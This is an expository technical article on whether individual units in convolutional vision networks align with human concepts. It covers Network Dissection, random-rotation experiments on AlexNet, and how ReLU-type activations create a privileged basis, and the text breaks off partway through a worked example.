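# What makes single units special in vision networks: activation functions, batch normalization, dropout, width, training time and objective

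## Units, bases and the count of concept-aligned units

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers to make a prediction, such as the name of the object shown. Each layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons, and each unit learns during training to respond to some pattern in the output of the layer below. Although no engineer assigns these patterns, some units come to respond mainly to things that people have words for, such as lamps, dogs or the colour red. The number of such units varies considerably between networks. Researchers have tied it to the activation function (the nonlinear step that ends a layer's computation), batch normalization (a rescaling of each unit's output during training), dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), layer width, training time and the task that the network learns.

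### Units and activation maps

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. An activation function then acts on the sum. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the image contains the filter's pattern. In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). The fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters.

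A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and its activation map, or one output coordinate of a layer without spatial positions. Some papers use the term more broadly, such as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which counts any single-number function of the input as a unit, including weighted mixtures of neurons. The narrow definition is more useful for asking whether individual axes are special, because under the broad one every direction is a unit.

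At each position, every unit in a layer outputs one number, and these numbers form a vector. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, has 512 units on a 14 × 14 grid (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*), so one image yields 196 vectors of 512 numbers each. The layer's native basis is the set of coordinate axes for these vectors, one for each unit.

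### The same response along other axes

Suppose a layer has two units, one for dogs and one for cars. A patch of dog gives the vector (4, 0) and a patch of car gives (0, 4). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the first new coordinate is the sum of the two units divided by √2, and the second is the car unit minus the dog unit, also divided by √2. The dog patch becomes (2.83, −2.83) and the car patch (2.83, 2.83). The rotation loses no information. The two points are still 5.66 apart, and a later layer can recover the amount of dog by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and multiplying by 0.71, which gives 4 for the dog patch and 0 for the car patch. But the individual coordinates now mean something different. The first has the same value for both patches, so anyone who inspected it alone would conclude that it stands for "dog or car".

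A rotation here is an orthogonal change of axes, which preserves all distances and everything that a linear readout can extract. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) give the general argument that rotating a layer need not change a network's output. Let f(x) be the layer's response to an image x, g the rest of the network, and Q a rotation. A network that receives the rotated response r = Qf(x) and computes g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same output as the original. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy even if concepts align with single units in one and are spread over several units in the other.

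### Privileged axes and aligned concepts

Unit axes can be "special" in two senses, which the literature often conflates. In the first, the architecture or training procedure treats these axes differently from rotated ones, which makes them a privileged basis. In the second, human concepts lie along the unit axes, so that one unit corresponds to one concept.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a basis is privileged. If you multiply every word embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word) by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that follow by the matrix's inverse, the model behaves as before, although each coordinate now holds something different. Nothing distinguishes the original coordinates, so the basis is not privileged. An activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry.

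Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with units but does not guarantee that they will, so whether concepts align with units has to be measured. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) loses this distinction when it introduces "privileged basis" as the idea that concepts are more likely to lie on individual neurons than on arbitrary directions. By that definition, a network whose concepts ignore the unit axes has no privileged basis, though it can still have one in Elhage and colleagues' sense. Alignment can also be partial, with the unit axes matching concepts better than random axes do but worse than some other set. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020)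 reports that units were a poorer basis for explanation than principal components, the axes along which the layer's activations vary most.

Alignment often fails because a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether some subtle resemblance linked the three, but synthetic images that excited the unit showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns.

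One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes some interference, since one active feature looks like faint traces of others. If each feature is rare, two seldom occur together and there is little interference. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

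If a layer has more features than units, some units must be polysemantic. But polysemantic units don't imply that there are more features than units, a distinction reflected in the title of the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. After the two-unit layer is rotated, both units mix dogs with cars, even though the layer has only two concepts in two dimensions.

### Network Dissection step by step

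To compare networks, researchers need to count how many concepts align with individual units. Bau and colleagues introduced a method for this, Network Dissection, in 2017, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes it most fully. The method treats each unit as a program that outlines a concept in an image, and scores how well the outline matches the concept.

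The outlines used for comparison come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five older image collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, people marked the labels pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels cover whole images, and software assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can carry several labels. A pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black", because the makers of Broden merged synonyms and dropped positions such as "left". They kept only labels with at least ten example images.

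Each image then goes through the network, which needs no further training, and the method records each unit's activation map. It sets a separate threshold for each unit so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. On a 14 × 14 grid, that is about one location per image on average. Every unit therefore has the same share of active locations, whatever the scale of its raw values.

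The map is much coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points. Pixels at or above the threshold form the unit's mask M. The fit between unit k and concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU, of this mask with the concept's labelled pixels L:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

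Both sums run over images x before the division, so the score is computed for the whole dataset rather than averaged over images. They leave out images with no labels in the concept's category, because a material, for instance, may be present but unlabelled.

Suppose a unit has 500 active pixels in total, a concept has 800, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union is 500 + 800 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,200, or about 0.083. Network Dissection calls a unit a detector when its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit qualifies, although four fifths of its active pixels lie outside the concept and it covers only an eighth of the concept's pixels. The threshold is low but well above chance. If a unit were active on a random 0.5% of pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers 1% of pixels would be about 0.003.

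The fixed active area also prevents units from matching large concepts. A mask that covers 0.5% of pixels cannot score above 0.04 against a concept that fills more than 12.5% of them, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that when they loosened the threshold, more units received labels for general concepts such as colours, and two units previously labelled as paintings and horses were both labelled "brown".

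A unit may pass the cut-off for several concepts, but the method keeps only the best match. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit. Ten units matched to "airplane" therefore add one to the score, and a polysemantic unit adds at most one. Detectors can greatly outnumber concepts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which applies the same cut-off to learned directions in the network ResNet-18, reports 407 detectors for 269 concepts.

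### The check against human judgement

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes from Places205. For an earlier study, raters had written a short phrase describing the image patches that most excited each unit, and other raters had confirmed or rejected the phrase. Units with a confirmed phrase counted as interpretable, and 194 of the 256 units in conv5 met this criterion.

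New raters then saw fifteen images for each interpretable unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters saw them in random order without their source.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Automatic labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
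| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do best in conv5, the layer that most of the later comparisons use, but their quality there varies by kind of concept. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, they score 75% on object units and 39% on texture units, compared with 90% and 96% for human phrases. On scene units they score slightly higher than human phrases, 86% against 81%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weaker labels in conv1 to the vocabulary, since Broden's colours and textures are adequate for only a minority of the units.

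The 71% applies only to the 194 interpretable units, so this test could not detect a label wrongly given to one of the other 62. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that raters who see only a unit's most active images also cannot tell when a label is too general. For example, "animal" fits every top image of a unit that responds only to pets. The IoU penalises such a label because the concept's many pixels outside the unit's mask enlarge the union. It was one of five measures, out of 18, that passed their checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

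### What a match is worth

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. Bau and colleagues had already reported in that 2017 paper that a different cut-off changes how many units pass but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparing networks by their counts, which is the main use of the count, but it does not make the absolute number meaningful.

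In Bau and colleagues' 2020 study, unit 150 of a scene-classifying VGG-16 had a low IoU with airplanes, 0.090, close to the 0.083 of the worked example. A simple threshold on this unit still separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights airplanes and everything else equally. The study used a later version of the method, with a 1% activation threshold and a segmentation model instead of hand-made masks.

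Gale and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They took the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and recorded their responses to ImageNet photographs. The responses to buses and to other classes overlapped too much to call any of the units a bus detector. The two findings are compatible because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even a modest error rate on the other 998 produces far more false positives than hits. If unit 150's errors were spread evenly, only about one in eighty of the images above its threshold would show an airplane. "Detector" therefore overstates the selectivity of a unit that responds to a concept far more than chance would predict but also responds to much else.

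Overlap is also a correlation, which leaves open whether the network uses such units for the concepts they match, a question raised in the 2023 critique. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2020 by switching units off. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and with the top twenty off it fell to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Across the layer, units that were important to more classes also matched concepts more closely. This is decent evidence that the network makes some use of matched units, but it does not show that a unit labelled "snow" holds everything the network represents about snow.

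Zhou and colleagues list several limits of their method. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room, or finer than its labels, such as the legs of wooden stools, scores badly even if its meaning is clear to a person. The enlarged maps can be off by a few pixels. The count misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly, so a low count may mean that the concepts are missing or that they are spread across units. The labels are another source of error. *Hide and Seek* (2026) found them unreliable in a repackaged version of Broden that uses image crops, though this is weaker evidence against the original pixel masks. The count also favours large networks, because more units mean more chances of a match.

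## Rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-authors argued that single units near the top of a vision network have no special meaning. They compared units with random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units in a layer with randomly drawn weights. For both units and random directions, they looked at the images that produced the strongest activation, using images the network had not seen in training. In a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as those for a unit did. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information in the high layers.

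The evidence was a judgement by eye of a handful of images per direction, with no score or count. If the claim is right, we can't learn anything about a layer's unit axes by counting its unique detectors, because any other axes would give roughly the same number. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides on Network Dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues ask whether concepts belong to individual units or to the whole feature space.

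### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues framed the dispute as two hypotheses. The first, which they treated as the default because of the 2013 result, is that most directions in the layer's space match some concept, so interpretable units are not unusual. The second is that such directions are rare, and units match concepts because training converges on a special basis. If the first is right, rotating the layer changes which concepts the axes match but leaves the number of matched concepts about the same. If the second is right, that number drops.

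The experiment used the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The rotation Q was drawn at random from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space. This was done by filling a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applying the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which removes from each column whatever overlaps with earlier columns and scales the remainder to length one. Because the normal distribution favours no direction, every rotation was equally likely. Network Dissection was then run on the rotated layer, with each new coordinate treated as a unit.

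The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues described this as inconsistent with the first hypothesis and consistent with the second.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also tried smaller rotations, Q^α, with α between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (the full rotation). Their released code has runs at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns each of 128 perpendicular planes by its own angle, and Q^α turns each plane by the fraction α of that angle. In a random 256-dimensional rotation, these angles are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the average cosine of the angle between a unit's original axis and its rotated axis is about sin(πα)/(πα).

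| α | Overlap with the original unit axis | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 21° |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 41° |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 76° |
| 1 | about 0 | 90° |

The number of unique detectors fell steadily as α grew, so the drop at α = 1 is unlikely to be specific to the full rotation. But a slightly different basis could still match more concepts than the unit axes do. Rotations of a 256-dimensional space have 32,640 degrees of freedom, and Q^α follows a single random path through them that would almost certainly miss such a basis. Finding one would require a search for the best rotation.

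### The same function from rotated axes

Rotating a layer by Q doesn't change a network's output if the next step applies the inverse, Qᵀ. In AlexNet, the step after conv5 is max pooling, which keeps each unit's largest value within a small window. Pooling treats each coordinate separately, so if we rotate conv5 itself, we have to add a step that applies Qᵀ before pooling. If we rotate the pooled output, pool5, we don't need an extra step. The next layer, fc6, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and replacing W with WQᵀ gives exactly the same result, since WQᵀQ = W.

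This proves that an equally accurate network exists for any rotation, but training might still have trouble finding it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 scene categories. They froze all layers up to pool5, reset the three fully connected layers above it to random weights, and retrained them, once on the unchanged pool5 output and once on a randomly rotated version. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it.

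The gap of 0.2 points is much smaller than the gain from retraining, so the rotation barely affected accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect, because every unit of fc6 connects to every input, and if the layer's random starting weights favour no direction, ordinary gradient descent learns equally well from rotated and unrotated inputs. The control is still useful because it confirms this in a real training run. Bau and colleagues concluded that a network can be accurate without interpretable units, so interpretability has to be measured separately.

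Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times each on two more AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both, which rules out a single unlucky draw of Q and a peculiarity of Places205. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they attributed to its higher starting count. The slides' figures for object concepts fit this explanation. Before rotation, 81 of the 256 units in the Places network were object detectors, covering 40 objects, compared with 49 units and 21 objects in the ImageNet network. If both networks lost 80% of their objects, the Places network would lose 32 and the ImageNet network about 17. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that scene training aligns concepts more tightly with units.

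### Why inspection by eye gave a different answer

The 2013 test and the rotation experiment measure different parts of a direction's response. Szegedy and co-authors looked only at the few images with the highest activations. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of all locations in a dataset of about 63,000 images, and a direction scores lower if it responds outside the concept or misses most of it.

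For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit in conv5 with the best axis of the randomly rotated layer. The unit did better for most of the concepts, both by IoU and by the look of its top images. For heads, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's, so a person who saw only the top images could easily have judged the axis and the unit equal.

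This explains much of the disagreement, though not necessarily all of it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also worked largely by eye, using both dataset images and synthetic images that strongly excite a direction, and found their experience broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did. They gave no counts, and they hand-picked the random directions they illustrated. The rotation experiment is also compatible with some random directions being interpretable, because a fifth of the unique detectors remained after the full rotation. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, since an unrelated mask would score far below the cut-off.

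### How fair a baseline is a random direction?

The random rotation is the right test of the 2013 claim, because that claim was about random combinations of units. It is a much weaker test of the idea that training converges on a special basis aligned with the units.

A random rotation can remove so many detectors because each new axis mixes all 256 units. The squares of an axis's weights add up to one, so a typical weight is only 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose one unit detects a concept covering 1% of pixels, and its output there is five standard deviations higher than elsewhere. The top 0.5% of its locations then all lie inside the concept, so its IoU is 0.5. After a random rotation, the largest weight that any of the 256 new axes gives this unit is about 0.18. If all units vary independently and by the same amount, the concept raises that axis by only about 0.9 standard deviations. The axis's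 IoU is then about 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.04. Real units are much less clean and are not independent, so this example is a simplification.

If the concept is instead spread evenly over four units, each unit still has an overlap of 0.5 with the concept's direction, far more than the 0.18 of the best rotated axis. Under the same assumptions, each would easily pass the cut-off, and the rotation would again sharply reduce the count. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a layer in which each concept has its own unit from one in which small groups of units share each concept. It shows that units are closer to concept directions than random axes are, but the concept directions could still lie some distance from any unit.

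It also does not show that a unit responds to only one concept. A unit that responds to both cats and cars still counts as a detector for one of them. It would probably lose that label after a rotation too, so the drop would look the same as for a unit that responds only to cats.

### Directions that do better than units

A stronger baseline is a set of directions learned from the layer's activations. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found such directions with K-means, which groups activation vectors and takes the centre of each group as a direction. They applied it to an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They scored each direction by how similar the five images that excited it most were to each other, using a similarity measure they had checked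 against human judgements. The learned directions scored higher than the units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 directions. But this score depends only on the top images, so it has the same weakness as the 2013 inspection.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) instead asked people, testing 481 participants across three experiments. They took 80 units from a ResNet50 and 80 from a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, decomposed the layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or the learned direction, next to nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first set, so guessing would be correct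 50% of the time.

In the first experiment by Colin and colleagues, people could sometimes succeed by noticing, for instance, that the contrasting images all showed monkeys, so the next two experiments used contrasting images from similar categories. Participants then got 85.1% right for learned directions and 76.2% for units in the ResNet50, and 81.5% and 77.1% in the VGG16. The advantage of learned directions grew with depth, which matters here because conv5 is a late layer. By this measure, units are well above chance but are not the best available axes. The experiments did not test random directions, so ranking random directions below units and units below learned directions requires combining studies that used different networks and measures.

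Colin and colleagues also measured how close the learned directions were to single units. Their score is 1 for a direction that consists of one unit and 0 for an even mixture of all units. The average was 0.40 in the ResNet50 and 0.45 in the VGG16. A direction with normally distributed random weights, ignoring their signs, would score about 0.2 at any usual layer width. The learned directions are therefore closer to single units than random directions are, but still far from matching them. Some of this difference from random may come from the decomposition itself, which tends to produce directions with many small weights.

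### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still cite the two results as opposites. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues contrast the finding of concept-aligned units with the 2013 finding of no difference, then cite Elhage and colleagues' argument that the answer depends on the architecture. That argument is about privileged bases, whereas the rotation experiment measures alignment with concepts. The argument and the experiment agree for AlexNet, because conv5 ends in a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) expects such activation functions to privilege the unit axes and says that activations may cluster around those axes as a result.

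Other papers reject single units more firmly than the evidence supports. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* suggests that, under superposition, interpreting single units may be no more principled than interpreting arbitrary directions. The rotation experiment contradicts this for AlexNet's conv5, where arbitrary directions did much worse. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the lack of a privileged basis among the limitations of studying neurons. But a layer like conv5 does have a privileged basis in Elhage and colleagues' sense, and the 80% drop is evidence that it also has one in the looser sense that concepts favour particular axes.

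*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a better-founded criticism. It faults Network Dissection for its fixed vocabulary, its restriction to units, and its assumption that matching a labelled concept is the same as being interpretable. But the limited vocabulary penalizes both rotated axes and original units, so it would explain the drop only if rotated axes responded to unlabelled patterns much more than units do.

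Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask instead when units align with concepts. (This is Junze Zhou, not the Bolei Zhou of Network Dissection.) According to earlier theory, a trained network recovers the hidden variables behind its data only up to an arbitrary linear mixture, so almost every unit should respond to a blend of variables. Yet researchers keep finding selective units. In Zhou and Klindt's model, the hidden variables are sparse and never negative, and a network learns to classify data generated from them. They prove that each unit of the best network encodes exactly one variable if the layer has as many units as variables, its outputs cannot be negative, and training favours small activations.

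The proof excludes rotations that mix variables because they need some negative weights, which would push some outputs below zero. Mixtures with only positive weights are excluded because adding several positive quantities gives a higher average for the same spread, and so requires more activation. In simulations with ten random starts, networks with and without a final ReLU both recovered the variables up to a linear mixture. Only the networks that had the ReLU and were trained on the sparse non-negative data ended up with one variable per unit.

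The result gives a reason why a layer might align hidden variables with its unit axes, but this alignment became much worse in the simulations when the variables could be negative. The proof also requires exactly as many units as variables, so it does not cover layers in superposition.

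## Why an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the unit axes

The rotation experiment shows that the units of AlexNet's conv5 match concepts better than random axes do, but it doesn't explain why. Part of the explanation is that the activation function acts on each unit separately. A short calculation shows that a network can compensate for any rotation of a linear layer's axes by changing its weights, but it can do this for a ReLU layer only when the rotation reorders the units.

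### Hiding a rotation in the weights

Two successive layers of a network compute W₂φ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and φ is the activation function. Let z = W₁x be the first layer's pre-activations. If we replace W₁ with QW₁, where Q is a rotation, the second layer receives φ(Qz) instead of φ(z). The second layer can compensate for the rotation if replacing W₂ with some other matrix restores the original output for every input.

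Without an activation function, replacing the second weight matrix W₂ with W₂Qᵀ always compensates for a rotation Q of the hidden layer, just as the same change to the weights of AlexNet's fc6 layer compensates for a rotation of pool5. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts from this case.

With an activation function φ, W₂Qᵀ still cancels the rotation Q if φ(Qz) = Qφ(z) for every z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general condition, requiring only that φ(Qz) = Bφ(z) for some invertible matrix B. For the ReLU, tanh and the logistic function, B always equals Q, so the simpler condition is enough.

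The ReLU fails this condition for a rotation by 45 degrees. If z = (1, −1), rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71). A different second matrix can't repair the mismatch either, as a second input shows:

| Pre-activations z | Original layer, ReLU(z) | Rotated pre-activations, Qz | Rotated layer, ReLU(Qz) |
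|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (1.41, 0) |

The original layer has different outputs for the two inputs, but the rotated layer has the same output for both, so nothing later in the network can separate them.

The AlexNet experiment in which a random rotation of pool5 barely affected accuracy is consistent with this, because that rotation came after the ReLU, where the next weight matrix can undo it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this to machine precision on a small network.

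Although later layers can read a layer's information equally well along any axes, the layer can't produce that information along arbitrary axes. A rotated version of pool5 preserves the layer's information but contains negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs, so no choice of weights would make the layer's own units take those values.

### Which changes of axes pass through

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the result extends beyond 45 degrees and the ReLU. Their theorem covers any activation function that is neither constant nor a straight line and is differentiable at all but finitely many points. The only matrices that pass through such a function reorder the units and multiply each one by a number.

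The proof compares derivatives. Suppose that a matrix A passes, with B as its counterpart after the activation function. For the first unit, with a₁ to aₙ as the first row of A and b₁ to bₙ as the first row of B, this means

φ(a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) = b₁φ(z₁) + … + bₙφ(zₙ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to z₁ gives

a₁φ′(a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ) = b₁φ′(z₁)

The right side depends only on z₁. If a₁ and a₂ are both nonzero, varying z₂ with z₁ fixed takes the argument of φ′ on the left through every value while the right side stays the same. The slope φ′ must then be constant, which makes φ a straight line. A nonlinear φ therefore allows only one nonzero entry in each row. Since A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns, so A reorders and rescales the units.

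The possible rescalings depend on the function. The ReLU allows positive factors, since ReLU(3t) = 3·ReLU(t), but not negative ones. Tanh allows a change of sign, since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), but no other factor. For example, tanh(2) is 0.96, but 2·tanh(1) is 1.52. Tran, Tran-Huu and colleagues (2024) prove the ReLU and tanh cases in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* and apply them to convolutional networks, where the matrix mixes channels the same way at every position. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, allows no rescaling at all.

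| Activation function | All invertible matrices that pass | Orthogonal matrices that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | every one | every one |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | reorderings with positive rescaling | reorderings |
| tanh, sine | reorderings with sign flips | reorderings with sign flips |
| GELU, logistic function | reorderings | reorderings |

The matrices in the last three rows can only reorder units, rescale their values or flip their signs, so none of them turns an axis into a new direction. For conv5, this reduces the 32,640 degrees of freedom of a rotation to zero, leaving only the finite set of reorderings. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that, for the ReLU, the matrices that pass determine the unit axes, because no other finite set of directions stays the same under all of them. The unit axes are therefore a property of the architecture, and a ReLU layer has a privileged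 basis in the strict sense.

However, the condition is all or nothing. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.99 it is almost a straight line, yet it allows exactly the same matrices as the ReLU. The symmetry argument therefore shows that a layer distinguishes its unit axes, but not how strongly.

### Rotating a trained layer before its ReLU

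An exact symmetry might matter little in practice if later layers could learn to compensate approximately for a rotation. Two experiments tested this on small convolutional networks called Myrtle CNNs, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Godfrey and colleagues took a network with about 87% accuracy and transformed the pre-activations of one layer. The transformation was either a random reordering with positive rescaling, which in theory the next layer can undo, or a random rotation, which it can't undo exactly. They then froze everything up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell significantly more with the rotations.

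Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a 92%-accurate network one after another, each time freezing the layers up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, and more for later layers. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. When they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, the error still rose significantly.

These results show that training adapts a layer's weights to its unit axes. The adaptation can't come from the starting weights, which are usually random. If they follow a normal distribution, W₁ and QW₁ are equally likely, so a rotation before training would make no difference on average, but after training it destroys much of what the layer has learned. The optimizer can also favour certain axes, but the activation function is enough to make the unit axes matter.

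The experiments don't imply that only one set of axes works. When Brown and colleagues trained the same architecture from different random starts, the networks reached similar accuracy without converging to the same basis. A layer's weights have to suit its axes, but many sets of weights can.

### Why features have an incentive to align

The symmetry argument rules out free rotation, but it doesn't predict where features will end up. Elhage and colleagues studied this with small networks whose features they defined themselves.

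The network that stored five features as a pentagon had no activation function on its two hidden units. Rotating the pentagon by any angle would have left the output unchanged, so its position relative to the unit axes was arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained the network to reconstruct its input from h. This network had five hidden units for ten features, each three quarters as important as the one before. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

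| Chance that a feature is present | Arrangement in the best network |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | each unit holds one feature |
| 20% to 50% | three units hold one feature each, and two units share three features |
| 15% | two units hold one feature each, and three units share five features |
| 12% | one unit holds one feature, and four units share six features |
| 5% to 8% | five units share eight features |
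| 4% or less | each of the ten features corresponds to a pair of units |

When features are common, the ReLU aligns them with individual units. When they are rare, the benefit of storing more features than there are units outweighs this effect, and the units become polysemantic. Even then, the features are arranged around the unit axes rather than in arbitrary directions. In the sparsest setting they occupy pairs of units, of which five units form exactly ten, so no single unit stands for a single feature.

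Elhage and colleagues point out a significant weakness of this model. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinearity, so the ReLU only makes the task harder. If the hidden layer has a bias (a constant added to each unit), training makes every bias positive. This keeps the units above zero, where the ReLU is linear, and in effect removes the privileged basis.

They therefore tried a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature. The function |x| bends at x = 0, and two ReLUs reproduce it exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A ReLU unit bends where its pre-activation is zero. A unit that reads only x₁ therefore bends in the right place for |x₁|, whereas a unit that reads x₁ + x₂ bends where x₁ = −x₂, which is useless for either feature alone. This gives features a reason to align with units. With three features and six units, the trained network used one unit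 for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side.

With 100 features and only 40 units, the outcome again depended on sparsity. Each unit represented a single feature when every feature was always present, and also when features were present 30% of the time. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Between those two levels, some units represented one feature and others several, and the most important features tended to have their own units.

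These networks are tiny and their features are artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to image classifiers. But the general pattern fits at least one real network, InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic units rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because high-level features, such as a floppy ear, occur less often than edges.

### Kinks that two networks must share

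The absolute-value task suggests more generally that if a network's computation depends on where its units bend, any other network that carries out the same computation may need to bend in the same places. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this into a theorem about two networks, A and B, which may have different weights and histories.

A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts A's pre-activations there into B's without losing information. The map may mix all the units, so weak alignment alone doesn't single out individual axes. In strong alignment, each of A's units is a nonzero multiple of one of B's units. By the theorem, if A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every unit that the task uses is strongly aligned at the earlier one.

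To see why, suppose that each network has two units in the earlier layer and that B's pre-activations are A's after the 45-degree rotation from the table above, so the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer. Let A's first pre-activation, z₁, rise from −1 to 1 while z₂ stays at 0.5. A's first unit switches on at z₁ = 0, so the response of A's next layer has a kink (a sudden change of slope) there. B's pre-activations are 0.71(z₁ − 0.5) and 0.71(z₁ + 0.5), so B's next layer has kinks at z₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = −0.5.

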